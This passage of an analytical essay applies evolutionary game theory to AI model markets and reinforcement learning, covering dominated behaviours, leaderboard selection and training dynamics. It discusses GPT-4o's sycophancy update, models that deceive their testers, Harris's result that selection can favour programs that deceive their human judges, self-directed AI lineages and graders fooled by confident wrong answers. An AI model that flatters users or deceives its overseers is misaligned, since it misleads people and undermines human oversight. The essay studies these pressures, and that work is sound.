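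Shocks can also remove behaviour that earns more on average. Imhof shows that cooperation can take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma if defectors' payoffs are volatile enough. In the safety-testing example, developers who skipped the tests earned 3 more than those who ran them. If testers' payoffs were steady, but an accident with one untested model drove customers away from all untested models, testing would take over once the volatility of skippers' payoffs exceeded √6 (about 2.45), which is large in a market where skippers earn between 5 and 7.

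In *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) studied learners with noisy payoffs instead of breeding populations. The learners follow a continuous version of exponential weights, in which each variant's share is proportional to e raised to the running total of its payoffs. The logarithm of the ratio of padded to plain is therefore the difference between their totals. It falls by 0.2 per unit of time, while the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to √t, so padded dies out at any noise level. The proof also covers blends and several rounds of elimination. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) likewise concludes that the source of the noise is crucial.

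Mertikopoulos and Viossat apply the shocks in a third place, to the payoffs that imitators see when they decide whom to copy. In their model, a dominated variant is sure to die out if it trails by more than half the *sum* of the two variances. Otherwise, either variant may win. With plain's volatility at 0.8, padded's payoff steady at 0.8 and equal starting shares, the standard formula for such a process gives plain an 88% chance of taking over and padded 12%.

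| What the shock changes | Plain and padded, with plain's volatility at 0.8 | If all variants earn the same on average |
|---|---|---|
| The number of copies (Fudenberg and Harris, Cabrales, Imhof) | Padded takes over | Only the least volatile survive |
| A learner's running totals (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas) | Plain takes over | All survive |
| Imitators' decisions (Mertikopoulos and Viossat) | Plain takes over in 88% of histories, padded in 12% | One takes over, with a probability equal to its starting share |

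The models differ in how gains and losses combine. A variant that loses 10% of its copies and then gains 10% ends up with 99% of what it had. When shocks affect the number of copies, this loss falls on the volatile variant. When they affect imitators' decisions, every user who joins plain leaves padded, and vice versa. The loss then falls on whichever variant is rarer, because the same number of users is a larger percentage of its total. A learner's totals add up instead of multiplying, so a gain and an equal loss cancel.

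Cabrales derived the first equation from births and the third from dissatisfied users who switch. He noted that the two differ by a single term, which in his theorem affects only how small the shocks must be. With shocks as large as plain's, that term raises padded's chance of winning from 12% to 100%.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that if imitators copy on the basis of payoffs added up over time, dominated strategies die out however strong the noise is.

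### Helpful behaviour as insurance

Long-run growth under risk can also preserve behaviour that people want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a paper from November 2026, ask when selection among AI systems would favour helping the people they depend on. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- A *lineage* consists of many copies that share a policy. Each copy independently takes an *aligned* action with probability f, spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. Otherwise it is *self-directed* and uses everything to produce more copies.
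- In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, a shock hits all copies at once with probability p. It might be a failure of shared weights or infrastructure.
- After a shock, people restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help.
- Lineages may also be able to restore themselves to some degree, and people may reward copies in normal times.

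No copy needs to care about people or plan ahead. The lineages that grow fastest in the long run simply become the most common.

If lineages cannot restore themselves and people give no rewards in normal times, the value of f that maximises long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The second is the reduction due to people restoring self-directed copies by mistake. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%:

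| Targeting accuracy | Share of aligned actions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85.5% or less | 0% |

The minimum accuracy comes from setting f to zero:

s = ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p) = 0.118/0.138 = 0.855

People who help all copies equally get no alignment, because aligned copies then do no better than unaligned ones during a shock and do worse the rest of the time.

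Suppose that a self-directed copy produces 1.5 copies in a normal generation, that a restored copy counts as one, and that targeting is perfect. The fastest-growing lineage is then the one in which a fifth of actions are aligned, because a lineage that is entirely self-directed disappears in the first shock. A forecast based on average payoffs would instead favour self-directed copies, which leave 1.47 copies on average, compared with 1.34 for aligned ones.

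The weakest assumption is that copies act independently, since copies of one model tend to behave alike. Lo and Zhao note that if all copies take the same action in each generation, mixing actions no longer protects the lineage, and the best policy is generally to take the same action in every generation. With the same numbers and 95% accuracy, selection favours no alignment under their formula for this case, compared with 15% for independent copies. Selection would favour full alignment only if accuracy exceeded about 99.4%.

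Alignment is also less useful as insurance for a lineage that can recover by itself. If alignment reduces normal output by 10% and the chance of a shock is 2%, it disappears even under perfect targeting once self-restoration is about 20% as effective as human restoration. Rewarding aligned copies in normal times is more dependable. If the extra reward that an aligned copy can expect makes up for the lost output, selection favours full alignment even without shocks.

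Targeting also takes effort, because someone has to tell aligned copies from self-directed ones. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among people removes those who make this effort, and alignment then disappears too.

Some alignment may still be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity shrinks it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. More people can restore more copies, which makes alignment more valuable to the lineages. In one set of simulations, alignment had to reach at least 32% of actions before AI became abundant enough to make the human population decline. The 1,000 runs differed only in the timing of the shocks, and alignment reached that level within ten human generations in 52% of them.

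## Which dynamic the market for AI models resembles

Padded earns 0.2 less than plain in every state, yet under the rules described so far it can die out, settle at a third of the market or take over completely. Which of these to expect depends on how choosers in a given market behave. Four questions help to find out:

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a variant that nobody uses enter? | No: an imitation dynamic, such as the replicator dynamic | Yes: an innovative dynamic, such as best response or Smith |
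| How do buyers form their shortlist? | From a fair sample of users: no variant gets extra attention | From a full list or a skewed sample: rare or common variants get extra attention |
| Do buyers compare payoffs or follow popularity? | They compare: under search or skewed copying, a dominated variant lasts only if payoffs keep moving | They follow popularity: a dominated variant can win outright |
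| Do shares move continuously or at each release? | Continuously: a variant that loses only to a blend is more likely to die out | At each release: such a variant is more likely to survive |

Much of the data on buyers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one programming interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's usage figures with records of firms that rent models from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Neither source covers people who chat with an assistant directly. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability.

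### New products arrive constantly, new traits less often

The number of models on OpenRouter rose from about 250 to about 650 during 2025. The ten most popular models in December had around 60% of usage. In September the same ten had about 30%, and in February they had none, because their developers had not yet released them. A rule that only enlarges or shrinks existing shares could not have predicted any of these ten from the models available in February.

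A new product can still carry old behaviours, so we also need to know how often new traits appear. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced one trait, the ability to handle images as well as text, through the family trees on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Developers there often fine-tune (further train) somebody else's model for their own purposes. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generation models, only 50 (0.2%) produced a model that could handle images. Of the fine-tuned models that could handle images, 94.5% had a parent that already could.

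About 60% of the image-capable models had no recorded parent. Some developers may have left the parent out of the record, but the pattern suggests that the trait mostly enters with newly built models and then spreads by copying. Image handling needs extra components and training data, whereas a developer can add padding with one line of instructions, so the 0.2% figure is probably far too low for a stylistic trait.

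Copying also changes models in predictable directions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases and the listed task in 23%. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than the parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so different developers tend to make the same changes.

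Some of those changes are unwelcome. A parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive terms, even where the original terms may forbid it.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressure from the market or from developers' habits. Their comparison of parents and children cannot show that selection favours thin documentation, however. The *Price equation*, a standard result in evolutionary biology, separates the two effects:

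change in a trait's average = Cov(f/A, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, f is its number of copies, A is the average number of copies per parent, and z′ is the average value among the parent's copies. The last average in the equation weights each parent by its number of copies. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the change during copying. Laufer and colleagues measured changes during copying. Documentation could therefore keep getting less detailed even if poorly documented models were no more likely to be copied than others, just as retraining can keep bringing back a fault.

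### How buyers form a shortlist

Personal recommendation seems to matter a great deal. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. One attributed 90% of their usage to recommendations. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on among their lab colleagues.

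Interviews with eight people recruited through one university can't establish how common this is, but the answers show which questions to ask. A researcher who takes advice from one randomly chosen colleague samples variants in proportion to how common they are, as in the replicator dynamic, while one who adopts whatever most of the lab uses gives common variants an extra advantage. OpenRouter's public ranking of models by usage could have a similar effect, because it shows buyers the most popular products first.

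Leaderboards that rank models by quality can also skew attention. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they have a stake in the results.

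"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that on some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests on Chatbot Arena, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired.

Appearing more often does not directly raise a model's score, because the scoring method estimates how likely the model is to beat each opponent. But it gives the developer more of the visitors' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. A developer whose models already appear often can therefore climb the leaderboard without making them much better at other tasks. When buyers pick from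 the top of the leaderboard, frequency is an advantage, though for developers rather than for individual models.

### Whether buyers compare

Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their requests to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms testing several models and settling on one. Choosing this way is closer to direct search than to copying.

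Prices offer a cleaner test because many companies host the same open model and charge different amounts. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its usage. Buyers clearly respond to price, but if they all moved to the cheapest host, a host would lose nearly all its usage after even a small increase. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, which may give some buyers good reason to stay with a more expensive one. Part of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host partly on price when customers don't name one.

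Choices between different models are harder to interpret. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. But a model that looks dominated on average may still be the best choice for some buyers, because benchmarks miss much of what buyers care about and different jobs need different models. Programmers mostly used models near the top of the benchmark range, while people translating text chose much weaker and cheaper ones.

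Buyers may also stop comparing models once they have built their work around one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, finds that price alone explains little about usage and that switching becomes difficult because of technical obstacles and habit.

Developers who build on other people's open models appear to respond more strongly to quality. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted which models developers built new ones on. Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's Llama family fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption because users of open models choose the best one by default.

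That would be close to the best-response dynamic, but two features of the data do not fit it. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives despite few recent releases, and Qwen rose gradually. Qwen's odds against all rivals combined grew at an average rate of 0.22 per month, close to the 0.2 at which plain gains on padded under the replicator dynamic. Many other rules could produce such a path. Popularity may have helped Qwen as well as quality, and the two are hard to tell apart when the best model is also the most popular.

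### Releases move whole groups of users

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), since replaced by Demirer and colleagues' study, found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly and that usage stabilises within weeks. The later study found that after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any users. Claude 4 Sonnet also drew its users mainly from Claude 3.7, though many stayed with the older model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, seems to have brought in new usage instead of taking it from rivals.

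Other events may have affected usage in the weeks around the release date. But usage around the Claude releases resembles the behaviour of choosers who look first at products of the same brand. In theory, such loyalty slows the elimination of dominated variants but does not prevent it.

In consumer apps, a new release can replace the old model completely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* notes that developers usually switch their own products to the new model when it comes out, whereas large companies with carefully tested systems move more slowly. When a developer changes the default, millions of users may switch on the same day without choosing to. In that case the developer makes the choice, and the selection payoff is whatever the developer considers in making it.

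### GPT-4o and the payoff to flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and made it very sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

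GPT-4o stayed in use, without the update, until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they missed its warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

Whether flattery was dominated depends on the stage:

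| Stage | Chooser | Evidence available | Did flattery pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training algorithm | Ratings of single answers, among other signals | Probably |
| Trial | OpenAI | Users' reactions over a short period | Apparently |
| After release | OpenAI | Public complaints and harmful examples | No |

The flattering behaviour won at two stages, so it was not strictly dominated there, and no elimination theorem would have predicted that it would disappear at those stages. It disappeared because OpenAI looked at different evidence after the release and put more weight on harm. The trial suggests that the flattering version might have gained share, at least at first, if users alone had chosen between the two.

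The protest in August is weaker evidence. The users wanted back the version of GPT-4o without the April update, and they may have valued its tone, its familiarity or the work they had built around it. But the protest does show that some customers will pay to keep a model after its developer has decided to replace it. The 0.1% who remained in February had to look for the model in a menu, so their number is weak evidence of how many people would have preferred it as the default.

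### Selection before release

Buyers see only the variants that a developer releases, though it may have tried many others. The Arena's operators allowed some companies to test several models anonymously and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta tested there in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

The best score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect of testing more candidates, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten candidates in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

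As a rough illustration, if each score has a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer among 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. With the same error, a candidate that is truly better than a single rival by 10 points will score higher 76% of the time. If it has 26 such rivals, it will come first only 19% of the time, because one of the others will usually have been lucky, so strong selection on a noisy score can easily lead to the release of a worse variant.

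A developer's private tests can also remove a behaviour that customers would never have detected. Suppose a developer puts a finished model through alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, finds that it deceives its testers, and shelves it. That decision alone keeps the model off the market, without a long period of competition. However, this works only for faults that the developer tests for and is willing to lose sales over.

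### Natural selection or domestication

These cases bear on a dispute about whether AI systems undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will, because AI systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. On his account, competing companies and armed forces would then favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

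Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection but is closer to domestication. People with foresight decide which systems to keep, and they can breed for obedience and docility, as farmers did with animals. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems if its customers want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous. The dispute continued in *PNAS* in 2026, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued for the evolutionary view and Boudry argued against it.

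The theorems about dominated variants apply whether the market resembles domestication or natural selection in the wild, because they need only payoffs and a rule for moving share between variants, and both processes have these. Domestication matters because it changes what the payoff includes. A developer that shelved a model because of its conduct would fit Boudry and Friederich's account.

But breeders can select only on what they observe, so foresight protects against an unwanted trait only to the extent that somebody has thought to measure it. In the GPT-4o case, the developer did not want a model that flattered users, but produced one because its measurements rewarded approval. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated token market, the pricing rule selected for wrong answers even though nobody wanted them.

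### When AI systems design their successors

Breeding animals is slow partly because mutations are small and random, but an AI system that writes its own successor could change almost everything in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) models this case. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no design recurs. People control only a program's *fitness*, the amount of computing power they give to its descendants.

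Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program can write only a successor slightly worse than itself, the population gets worse forever. Nor does the fittest program always leave the most descendants. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 2 but writes successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but writes successors with a fitness of 1.5, and that later generations stay at those levels. Starting from one copy each, the lineages grow as follows:

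| Generation | A's descendants | B's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 38 |

Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation its *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A test for domination that compared only A and B, not their descendants, would give the wrong winner.

Harris then adds a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must produce, with a probability of at least η, a locked copy of itself that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges to the highest fitness that the tree can reach, f*. The proof has four steps:

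1. Choose a level a just below f*, and call locked programs with a fitness above a the elite. Choose a high enough that (1 − η)f* is below it.
2. Programs outside the elite with a fitness of a or less multiply by at most a per generation.
3. Unlocked programs with a fitness above a send at least a fraction η of their offspring into the elite. Outside the elite they therefore multiply by at most (1 − η)f*, which is also below a.
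4. Some locked line has a fitness above a, so it outgrows everything outside the elite, and the elite takes over. Since a can be as close to f* as we like, the average fitness tends to f*.

In practice, η-locking means always keeping exact copies of earlier systems among the competing ones, so that a bad redesign cannot eliminate them.

The most worrying result is that selection can maximise deception along with capability. Suppose that people allocate computing power by judgement, and that a program gains fitness both from real capability and from deceiving its judges. If the two contributions add up and evolve independently, total fitness is highest when both are at their maximum. Because total fitness converges to its maximum, each contribution must converge to its own.

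Honesty is again strictly dominated, because among equally capable programs an honest one always has lower fitness than one whose deception works. If capability contributes 1.5 to fitness and deception adds 0.2, honest programs fall from half of the population to 1% in about 37 generations. If capability contributes 10, the same bonus is a smaller fraction of the total, and the fall takes about 232 generations. Honest programs still die out in the limit, but growing capability would give people more time to notice.

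The result depends on deception being an advantage. If judges caught deceivers often enough and cut their computing power, deception would be a disadvantage, and the same proof would favour honest programs. Harris leaves out such reactions, communication between AI systems, and the possibility that systems change how they design successors in response to what others do. Another strong assumption is that a program's skill at deceiving people is independent of its skill at designing capable successors. A program good at deception may also be better or worse at design.

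Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing from deceiving a human judge. This is easier to do for speed or accuracy than for the conduct that alignment tests measure. It also doesn't remove the risk of rare disasters. Even if nearly every program reaches the highest fitness, expected harm can be unlimited when a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

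### Users, firms and developers

For people who use an assistant directly, the developer's choice of default model matters most. This choice resembles a best response by a single chooser, made in large steps, with a payoff that combines ratings, revenue, reputation and safety tests. A behaviour that lowers this payoff can disappear overnight, and one that raises it can reach nearly everyone just as fast. Where users choose for themselves but follow the majority around them, a default model that pads its answers can drive out a rival that doesn't, if the default is common enough.

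Firms that buy through a programming interface come closer to the Smith dynamic, with some error and a good deal of inertia, because they search, test and switch to something better without always finding the best. Leading models lose their place within months, so the firms' payoffs keep changing, which is the condition under which dominated variants survive direct search. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months and raises payoffs by 1.0, and each generation has a plain version and a padded one worth 0.2 less. If firms switch to any better version, at a monthly rate equal to the gain, the padded versions' market share swings between about 22% and 35% indefinitely. If firms always picked the best version, padding would die out. Real firms are probably somewhere in between, so padding would persist at a lower level, and a developer that stopped offering a padded version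 would end it.

Developers who build on open models mostly imitate one another. They choose a popular and capable base, inherit its traits and make many of the same changes. A fault in a strong base can therefore spread widely, as padding did when it came with coding skill. Copying can also erode useful habits. Licences change in 15% of copies. If copies lost a safeguard at that rate and never regained it, the safeguard would disappear unless models with it were copied at least 18% more often than models without it.

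## Which dynamic training resembles

Before users, firms and developers choose among finished models, a training algorithm has already shifted probability among the behaviours each model could show. An assistant that pads half of its answers contains a population of two variants, plain and padded, whose shares are their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the selection payoff. One form of reinforcement learning follows the replicator dynamic exactly, but the form closest to common practice can favour a strictly dominated behaviour for most of a training run.

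### Learning that follows the replicator equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, started from a psychological theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s. A learner picks actions at random. After each action, the probability of that action moves a small fraction of the way towards 1, in proportion to the reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of action i, rᵢ its reward, R the average reward and δ the fraction per unit of reward. Action i gains δrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when the learner picks it and loses δrⱼpᵢ when the learner picks another action j. Weighting these changes by how often they happen gives an average change of

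δpᵢ(rᵢ − R)

This is the replicator equation in small steps. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learner's path converges to that of the replicator equation as the steps shrink.

A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for each option, and the *softmax* formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Real models do this one token at a time, but the mathematics is simpler if each whole behaviour has its own logit. The logarithm of the ratio of two behaviours' probabilities is then the difference between their logits.

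*Policy gradient* methods change the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. That direction depends on how one measures the size of a change, and the *natural* policy gradient measures it by the effect on the probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that each logit then changes at a rate equal to its behaviour's reward, plus a shift common to all logits. The log-ratio of two behaviours' probabilities therefore changes at a rate of rᵢ − rⱼ, as in the replicator dynamic, so the elimination theorems apply.

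Exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge, do the same in separate steps. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the natural gradient takes a lot of computation for a large neural network, because it requires inverting a very large matrix.

### The extra factor in the ordinary gradient

The ordinary policy gradient measures a change by its size in the logits. Raising zᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. The average reward therefore changes at a rate of

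pᵢ(rᵢ − R) = pᵢAᵢ

where Aᵢ, the *advantage*, is the behaviour's reward minus the average. Each logit moves at this rate, so the log-ratio of behaviours i and j moves at pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

The extra factor pᵢ comes from sampling. A behaviour that makes up 1% of the sampled answers receives 1% of the reinforcement. One could cancel the factor by dividing by pᵢ, but rare behaviours would then cause very large, erratic updates. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason sampled updates have higher variance without the factor.

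With only plain and padded, plain gains on padded under either gradient, but the ordinary one slows down as padded gets rare:

| Padded's probability falls from 50% to | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 33 |
| 1% | 23 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 2,500 |

The learning rate sets the unit of time, so a developer could shorten the times in either column. But each further tenfold reduction takes about 12 more units under the natural gradient and about ten times as long under the ordinary one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that the shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that no better general rate is possible for this method.

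### How the second-best behaviour gains on the best

A third behaviour can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose that a model initially gives a plain answer 1% of the time, a padded answer 49% of the time and a useless answer the other 50%. The average reward is 0.402:

| Behaviour | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.006 |
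| Padded | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.398 | 0.195 |
| Useless | 0 | 0.50 | −0.402 | −0.201 |

The log-ratio of plain to padded moves at 0.006 − 0.195 = −0.189. Under the replicator dynamic it would rise at 0.2, and plain would catch up with padded after about 19.5 units. Solving the equations for the ordinary gradient gives this path instead:

| Time | Plain | Padded | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
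| 100 | 0.19% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 8,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.02% |

Plain answers don't become as common as padded ones until about time 7,700. Padded answers gain at first because useless answers keep the average low, which gives padded answers a large advantage that the algorithm reinforces in nearly half of all samples. Once useless answers are rare, the advantage of padded answers is close to zero. But by then only 7 answers in 10,000 are plain, so their logit rises by about 0.00015 per unit of time.

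Mei and colleagues worked out that, with three behaviours, the probability of the best one stops falling by the time it is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)) times as common as the worst, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards from best to worst. Here that threshold is 2, and plain answers start out only a fiftieth as common as useless ones. The threshold is higher when the reward for plain answers is closer to the reward for padded ones.

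*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly from starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, but if the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes over 7,000 steps to escape. The delay can be far longer when there are many possible situations. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed problems in which the method takes exponentially long to make substantial progress.

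Under exact gradients, a strictly dominated behaviour still dies out in the limit. But the dynamic is not monotone, because the common behaviour has an advantage over the rare one. Majority copying also favoured the common variant, but there the dominated variant could win permanently.

### Changing the update or the objective

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor with a one-line change to the training code and call the result neural replicator dynamics. They illustrate the need for it with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by making the same choice as an opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measure *regret*, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout.

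Regret stays nearly constant with exponential weights, however long the game, but grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds with the ordinary gradient. Adding a third action that always forfeits makes the ordinary gradient's regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds, although no sensible player would use that action. In three small card games with changing rewards, a neural network trained with the modified rule also came closer to equilibrium than one trained with the ordinary gradient.

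Mei and Osband instead weight each update by how surprising the behaviour is and by its advantage, so that rare failures stop reinforcing the second-best behaviour. They prove that this leads to the best behaviour when every situation has its own logits, but give a counterexample in which situations share parameters and training gets stuck. In tests with a small image-classifying network, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

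A more common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many behaviours. Mei and colleagues prove that training with this bonus converges exponentially fast. But it converges to the same mixture that choosers reach under the logit rule, with the weight on the bonus in place of the noise, so padded keeps a lasting share.

Developers often also penalise a model for moving away from the version it started from. In the equations of *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), a penalty with weight β makes the log-ratio of two behaviours' frequencies settle at its starting value plus (rᵢ − rⱼ)/β, where rᵢ and rⱼ are their rewards. If padded and unpadded answers start out equally common and β is 0.04, padded answers fall to 0.7% of the total when they earn 0.2 less reward, but only to 38% when they earn 0.02 less. The penalty therefore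 preserves faults that reduce reward only slightly, in proportion to how common they were before training.

### Training on groups of answers

Many developers of language models use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) defines each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58.

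Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the resulting dynamic for a grader that makes mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers that the grader passes, minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. The probability p of a wrong answer changes at a rate of

−η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and grading errors only slow this down. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial grading errors, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

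Their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing, but real graders are easier to fool in some ways than in others. A grader might pass 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.6, but pass 95% of wrong answers with confident explanations. These wrong answers then get more reward on average than correct ones, and training that selects accurately on reward will favour them.

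Researchers analysing GRPO disagree about what happens to two behaviours with equal rewards. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that their ratio stays fixed, apart from random drift. Rad and colleagues conclude that the one that starts out more common takes over. The difference comes from the factor pᵢ, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar leave out by assuming a natural gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues likewise find that the natural gradient preserves the ratio and the ordinary gradient amplifies it.

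For example, suppose a model initially produces one correct solution 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 60%. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of the two solutions grows from 3:1 to about 10:1 by the time wrong answers fall to 6%. A safer way of reaching the same answer can therefore nearly disappear even though it always receives as much reward.

The same pressure towards common behaviour is stronger if the reward measures popularity. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model without access to the right answers samples several answers to each question and rewards those that match the majority. An answer's reward then depends on how common it is, so a wrong answer that is the most common at the start tends to displace the others. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls this loss of alternatives "selection-induced diversity collapse"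 and adds a reward for novelty to counter it.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong such a counterforce must be. In one version, the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and the counterforce pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often. With ten possible answers, if the weight on this pull is below 0.1, the only stable outcome is collapse onto a single answer. Above about 0.28, the only stable outcome is an even spread. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. Treating all answers alike doesn't change their ranking, so it can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it the most common one.

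Hwang and Hwang also trained a small model on a set of mathematics problems with a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but single attempts were correct less often. The bonus has to be two to three times larger if the developer adds it after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### Behaviours that share parameters

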